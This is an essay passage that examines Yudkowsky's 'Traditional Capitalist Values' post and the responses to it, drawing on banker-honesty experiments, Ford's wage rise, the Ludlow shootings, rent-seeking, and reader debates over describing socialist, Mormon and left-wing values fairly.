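Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the test with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East, for about $14 a toss. Questions about work made no significant difference to what the bankers reported. In the Middle East, it is unclear whether the questions brought banking to mind. Of the 71 people there who answered the work questions and were then asked to complete a word ending in "ock", 47 wrote "clock" and only two wrote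 "stock". A similar check in the Asia-Pacific sample indicated that the questions had brought banking to mind, but they still had no significant effect.

The banks chose whether to take part, and those with something to hide had good reason to refuse. The researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). The bankers who took part were not perfectly honest either, since the Asia-Pacific group reported more wins than a fair coin would produce, whether or not they had just been thinking about work. Together, the two experiments give little support to the idea that banking itself makes people dishonest, but they don't settle whether some banks do.

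Yglesias (2025), in *Capitalism needs honor and ethics*, blames an argument by the economist Milton Friedman for weakening ethics across business, not only in banking. Friedman argued in 1970 that an executive who spends company money on good causes is giving away what belongs to shareholders. Yglesias finds this sensible but thinks it has gradually eroded the values that Friedman took for granted. He contrasts baking bread with designing advertisements to make college students drink more. The advertising example exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's list. The advertiser may deal honestly with a willing client and supply exactly what the client wants, so his work would still count as noble under Value 1.

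### Ford and the coal miners

Yudkowsky himself offered two counterexamples. He recalled a Wall Street Journal editorial that called Henry Ford a "traitor to his class" for paying more than the going wage, and he mentioned coal miners who were shot at for trying to form a union. One commenter thought the editorial sounded made up, and another agreed that it needed a citation.

The Henry Ford's *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014) recounts that Ford and his vice-president James Couzens announced on 5 January 1914 that they would double wages to five dollars a day. The Spectator's *Sensationalism in Profit-Sharing* (1914) put the rise at about 50 per cent in most cases and nearly 100 per cent in many. On 7 January the Wall Street Journal accused Ford of "economic blunders, if not crimes". It also complained that he was bringing spiritual principles into a field where they did not belong. Neither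 attack includes the words "traitor to his class". Yudkowsky seems to have remembered the hostility correctly, but the quotation is doubtful.

The same sceptical commenter was largely right that Ford raised wages because he was losing too many workers. Low-skilled workers found the assembly line boring and kept leaving. After the raise, absenteeism fell sharply and productivity increased, according to The New York Sun's *Dark Side Of Ford's $5 Day*. Ford later called the five-dollar day "one of the finest cost-cutting moves we ever made", as quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Did Henry Ford Double His Minimum Wage?* (2014). He also argued that high wages spread buying power through the economy. The commenter was right that the workers' own car purchases could not have repaid Ford, but Ford's claim was about total spending. After the 1929 crash, he raised wages to seven dollars a day,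 hoping to start a recovery, but orders fell.

Ford's case fits Mueller's account well, since treating workers better was profitable and most of his rivals had failed to see it. It is weaker evidence of Ford's generosity. The company also sent investigators, whom critics compared to secret police, to check that workers were sober and hardworking.

The shooting of miners is well documented. On 20 April 1914, at Ludlow in Colorado, National Guardsmen and mine guards fired on a camp of striking coal miners and their families, and the tents burned. About twenty people died, including eleven children. The Public's *Violence and Lawlessness in Colorado* (1914) reprinted an angry account from the American Federation of Labor. The Federation was not a neutral source, but its account was right about the shooting and the fire. It also complained that the man who controlled the coalfields, evidently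 John D. Rockefeller Jr., claimed to be defending individual liberty.

Yudkowsky thought that Graham, Barnum or Buffett would regard such people as "the inheritors of mere kings", and he asked whether this was a no true Scotsman fallacy. In the example that gives the fallacy its name, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he meets one who does, he saves his claim by changing its meaning, replying that no *true* Scotsman would. An admirer of capitalism can condemn Ludlow without changing what he means, because value 2 forbids violence and value 22 requires consent. He can say that the mine owners broke his rules.

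The fallacy appears when he moves from what capitalists should do to what they do. One commenter wrote that capitalism is a win-win because coercion is not part of it. On that definition, no amount of shooting could count against capitalism, but we also can't learn from it how often mine owners use guns. It would also be unfair to disown the mine owners and still give capitalism credit for their coal. Anyone who defends capitalism by its results has to count the actual businesses, including the ones he is ashamed of.

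### Rent-seeking

One commenter objected that firms can profit not only by making things people want but also by rent-seeking, which means gaining wealth through privileges or transfers instead of production. For example, a company that persuades the government to keep out foreign competitors can charge more without improving anything. Another reader replied that rent-seeking isn't really part of capitalism and happens under every economic system. That may be true, but you can't tell from a firm's profits whether they came from production or rent-seeking.

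Yudkowsky partly anticipates the objection in his list. Under value 19, bribing politicians to pass laws that transfer wealth could well qualify as exploitation. Value 14 counts trying to vote yourself rich as a get-rich-quick scheme, and value 23 is to keep the government out of the game. But most rent-seeking involves no bribe. A firm can lobby openly for a tariff or a licensing rule and sincerely believe that the country needs it.

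Reputation offers little protection here, because the people who pay are not parties to the deal. Suppose a tariff costs each of a million customers $10 and brings a firm $6 million. The customers lose $10 million between them, but few will spend time fighting over $10. The firm and its friends in government deal with each other year after year, so they have good reason to keep their promises to each other.

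## How did readers respond, and can other value systems be described this way?

"Traditional Capitalist Values" has 65 points and 103 comments on LessWrong, and some of the comments were posted years later. Of the 22 posts Yudkowsky wrote between 11 and 31 October 2008, excluding a meetup notice, only two have more comments, but "Dark Side Epistemology", from the same day, has a much higher score of 125 points. Readers reposted the essay in September 2012, and the repost got 9 points and 24 comments. Few later writers seem to have cited it, and most of the discussion has stayed on LessWrong.

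### The objection from finance

The sharpest dispute was over Yudkowsky's premise that a real value system sounds noble to the people who hold it. A commenter who had worked in finance said Yudkowsky had "NO IDEA" how most people in finance think about life. He said he knew many people who thought anything deserved mockery simply for producing warm fuzzies, and he offered to call them and get them to post. He agreed that Hitler and Stalin got warm fuzzies from their ideologies, but denied that everyone who behaves badly needs them. His counterexamples included Genghis Khan and the typical "most popular girl in school".

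*money talks* (2007), a blog post from before the crash, gives him some support. Its writer could not think of any acquaintance who worked in finance mainly for the good it does, and found people at startups more idealistic than people at hedge funds. This evidence is limited to the writer's acquaintances. Still, Paul Graham knows startups better than any other part of business, so Yudkowsky may have drawn on an unusually idealistic group to settle an argument about banks. But people who choose a job for the money, as many honest dentists presumably did, can still have a morality.

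Replying to a commenter he called Michael, Yudkowsky limited his claim to people who think of themselves as having a morality. He asked whether Michael's acquaintances had worked-out philosophies of evil or were "just doing whatever". He said he would not want to meet anyone with such a philosophy, though he was curious about what went on in their minds.

The narrower claim is safer but close to true by definition. Another commenter had already suggested replacing "noble" with "virtuous", and admitted that this would make the claim nearly a tautology, because any consistent set of values approves of itself. The narrowing also weakens what Yudkowsky can infer from how a creed sounds. The original claim implied that "grab all the money you can get" could not be anyone's real creed, but under the narrower claim it may accurately describe a banker who has no morality. To rule that out, you would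 already have to know that the banker has one, which the critics of 2008 doubted. Yudkowsky can still say that Graham and Buffett don't admire grabbing, but his argument doesn't show how many people in finance agree with them.

Another commenter thought the values were sensible but hard to keep in mind at once, so that some people, even some who rise to the top, end up caring only about making money by any means. This is plausible for a bank, which measures its profits every quarter and hardly measures the other values. It would also explain how someone could start with Yudkowsky's list and end up with the creed he called a caricature.

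Two readers disagreed with Yudkowsky about capitalism's appeal. They thought its appeal was that it works well even when people are selfish, so a society doesn't have to rely on a limited supply of altruists. One of them described it as a belief that anyone who chases as much money as possible will be forced to do other people more good than harm. This belief is awkward for Yudkowsky because it sounds noble yet permits something very like grabbing. However, it depends on a factual claim, and black-swan bets are an exception to that claim.

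The rudest objection was that cancer cells, if they were intelligent and needed to think themselves moral, could come up with a similar list. That is right as far as it goes, and Yudkowsky's premise practically implies it. If good and harmful systems are equally likely to produce a noble list, then finding one tells you nothing about which kind of system you have. In terms of probability, the list multiplies the odds that the system is good by

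P(noble list | good system) / P(noble list | harmful system),

which is 1 if the two probabilities are equal. But the particular entries can still be informative. Cancer cells could honestly list growth and hard work, but they could not honestly claim to trade only by consent or to leave the other side some of the gain. You have to compare the entries with what the cells do to find that out.

### Beliefs or behaviour first

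In *[SEQ RERUN] Traditional Capitalist Values*, the 2012 thread, a reader called torekp wanted to begin with that comparison. He called Yudkowsky's advice dubious and thought it better to study a system's values as people practise them, by looking at which behaviour it rewards and punishes. Another reader, ewbrownv, answered that you should start with what the members believe and then look at how their actions differ, because otherwise you will never predict how they would respond to a new situation.

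torekp's reply was about base rates. If many people have professed beliefs A, B, C and D and then done W, X, Y and Z, the next person who professes A to D will probably do most of W to Z. Since we usually want to predict what people will do and not what they will say, he thought past actions were the most important evidence.

Each of them is right about a different kind of prediction. The bonuses that Lehman and Bear Stearns never took back are a better guide to what the next failing bank will do than anything its executives say about merit. The bailout was a less familiar situation. On 29 September 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the first version, with Republicans voting 133 to 65 against it. Someone who had listened to free-market politicians say that government should stay out of the market would have had a better chance of predicting this than someone who thought they only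 wanted to enrich Wall Street. The vote is only modest evidence for ewbrownv's view, since many voters hated the bailout and an election was five weeks away.

Viliam_Bur, a third participant, pointed out that it is hard to judge a system by its record because its supporters can always say that the earlier attempts were not the real thing. He didn't think critics could simply dismiss this excuse, since some systems really are new, or different enough from the old version to work better. He suggested asking supporters how they planned to fix the earlier failures, and insisting on a very specific answer. This is more useful than arguing over whether the mine owners at Ludlow were true capitalists, because someone who says they weren't still has to explain what would stop others from acting the same way.

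### Socialists and Mormons

One commenter on the original post wished other systems would get the same favourable treatment, and asked if anybody wanted to describe communism, socialism, monarchy or plutocracy from the inside. A later reader, Larks, overlooked this request and found it strange that nobody had even considered a "Traditional Socialist Values" post. Larks, who was "no fan of socialism", then wrote one.

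A reader with socialist friends thought the values Larks had chosen were pretty good but suggested adding solidarity. The reader explained that it is easy to offer people an opportunity that only a few will get, and that the serious task is to make sure everyone has the means to flourish. Larks added it. Solidarity is about as central to socialism as honest dealing is to trade, so even a fair-minded critic had missed something large until someone who knew socialists pointed it out.

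The same reader admired how the founders of Drinking Liberally, a network of social clubs, summarized American liberalism: "It is better to live for others than only for yourself." The reader liked it because one person could build a life around that ideal and another around its opposite. That is a good test for any entry on a list of values. Many people reject the idea that nobody has a right to a job, so it distinguishes capitalists from other people better than honest dealing, which hardly anyone openly rejects.

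Another reader tried to imagine the list of values a devout Mormon would write and got stuck on sex before marriage. The only reason he could think of for opposing it was "I despise all that is good and joyful in life", followed by a villain's laugh. He knew this was the kind of caricature Yudkowsky had warned against, and it worried him that he couldn't do better.

Other readers tried to help. One had enjoyed watching a large Mormon family whose members fitted together beautifully, and could see how someone might take that beauty for a moral good. Another said that their socially conservative friends had seen premarital sex as chaotic and loveless because it lacked the security and loyalty of a family. Desrtopa suspected that some of the values would rest on purity, and reminded the first reader that an outsider need not find them compelling.

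Another response warned about reasons that are too easy for outsiders to accept. A reader of the Mormon novelist Orson Scott Card noticed that Card's stories keep giving non-religious arguments against premarital sex, and that the argument changes every time. One argument is that couples who haven't had a long courtship probably have a hidden imbalance of power. The reader thought Card hadn't reached his conclusion through any of these arguments, because he believes God commanded abstinence before marriage and can only speculate about why. A list of such arguments might sound reasonable to an atheist and still leave out the main thing a Mormon believes.

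A commenter who had studied law may have identified why the capitalist list was easier to write. The commenter usually thought people with bad economic ideas were mistaken but not immoral, but found many social policies so abhorrent that it was hard to take their supporters seriously. It also helped that Yudkowsky had grown up with the values he was describing.

HuffPost's *How to Be a Liberal-Conservative-Socialist-Anarchist* takes an easier approach and collects what its writer thinks each of several traditions gets right. The writer takes from conservatism the idea that people may need discipline and tradition to form them as much as they need freedom. In 2012, Viliam_Bur had similarly suggested combining the good parts of all reasonable value systems. This may be a good way to improve your own values, but it leaves out whatever you don't already find attractive, which for a secular reader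 would probably include the commandment.

### Asking the other side to check

Yudkowsky never suggested a way to check whether a description of someone else's values is accurate, but two readers in *[SEQ RERUN] Traditional Capitalist Values* came upon one by accident when one corrected the other's guesses. Manfred had responded to the list's warning about charity with only explosion noises, and Decius offered two guesses about what he meant. Manfred said the first was bad mind-reading, both because it was wrong and because Decius had written it from his own point of view instead of Manfred's. The second guess was closer, and Manfred then explained what he had meant.

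The year before, in 2011, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan had proposed a formal version of this kind of check. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had claimed that liberals could explain conservative views accurately but that conservatives could not do the same for liberal ones. Caplan responded with an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in an online chat room and pretend to be a liberal. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarian social scientists, with libertarian readers as the judges.

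If sixty readers voted at random, about ten would pick Caplan. If thirty picked him, he would clearly have failed. A person could pass by learning the right phrases without much grasp of the reasons behind them, though an hour of questions makes that harder. The test also can't show whether liberals live by what they say. It adds a judge who holds the view and can reject a description even if its author finds it generous and fair.

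Yudkowsky's list never faced such a test, but some readers judged it informally. One wrote years later that its positions were close to his or her own, "Not exact, but close." Another asked who thinks it immoral for a billionaire who pays 40 million in tax to want to pay less, then withdrew the comment. PK, who knew Graham's work well, objected to what Yudkowsky wrote about finance after the list. These reactions suggest that most of the list would pass, but they come from a handful of volunteers on a website that Yudkowsky founded, who are not neutral judges.

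### Yudkowsky on the left

In June 2017, Yudkowsky tried a similar exercise on the political left, in a reply that Caplan published on the blog EconLog. Caplan's theory was that "The Left is anti-market and the Right is anti-Left." Yudkowsky thought the first half must be wrong, because most people on the left would deny it, whereas people on the right would happily admit to being against the left. He called it an important principle to pay attention to what people say they do and don't believe and want.

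His own theory was that the left judges markets by the standards it applies to people. He imagined fifty people living on their own, as humans did for most of their evolution. If one offers fifty carrots to another for a haunch of antelope, the price depends on past favours and how hard each of them worked, so a low offer is an insult. Yudkowsky thought that people on the left also see a wage of $8 an hour as a judgment about how hard someone works and how much she needs and deserves. An economist sees only the wage at which the supply of that kind of labour equals the demand for it. When the economist asks people not to interfere with the wage, people on the left hear him say that $8 an hour is what she deserves.

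Yudkowsky wanted to help poor workers by giving them money, without changing the price of their labour. Suppose an hour of someone's work brings in $10 for her employer. At a minimum wage of $15, the employer loses $5 on every hour and has no reason to keep her. If he pays $8 and the government adds $7, she gets the same $15 and keeps her job. The example favours Yudkowsky because the minimum wage is higher than the $10 her work brings in. If the employer pays $8 only because she has nowhere else to work, a minimum of $9 would raise her pay and still leave him a profit.

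Several readers thought Yudkowsky had ended up agreeing with Caplan. One called the post a long-winded way of saying that the left is anti-market because markets are unfair. Another thought that Caplan had observed an effect and Yudkowsky had explained its cause. Lewis, who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, doubted the explanation. He pointed out that some cities had replaced rules requiring a minimum number of parking spaces with rules setting a maximum. He took this as a sign that progressives want to control markets whatever the result, which a concern for fair prices would not explain.

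Alex made a better objection. In his experience, people on the left usually hear the argument that someone who earns $8 an hour deserves $8 and someone who earns millions deserves millions, rather than an argument about supply and demand. If so, they have understood their opponents correctly. Yudkowsky's 2008 list gives Alex some support, since it includes getting ahead on merit. In a later exchange on LessWrong, a woman living in rural poverty similarly connected "Traditional Capitalist Values" with the idea that money is society's just reward.

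The theory also falls short of Yudkowsky's own standard from 2008, because few people on the left would feel warm fuzzies on reading that they mistake a price for an insult. A reader named Bill Roberts, who seemed to speak for them, asked how anyone was supposed to survive on $8 an hour and said that the wealthy control resources through "their vast powers of coercion and violence". Yudkowsky's fifty people with their carrots and antelope have no such powers, so his account leaves out one of the main things Roberts was angry about.
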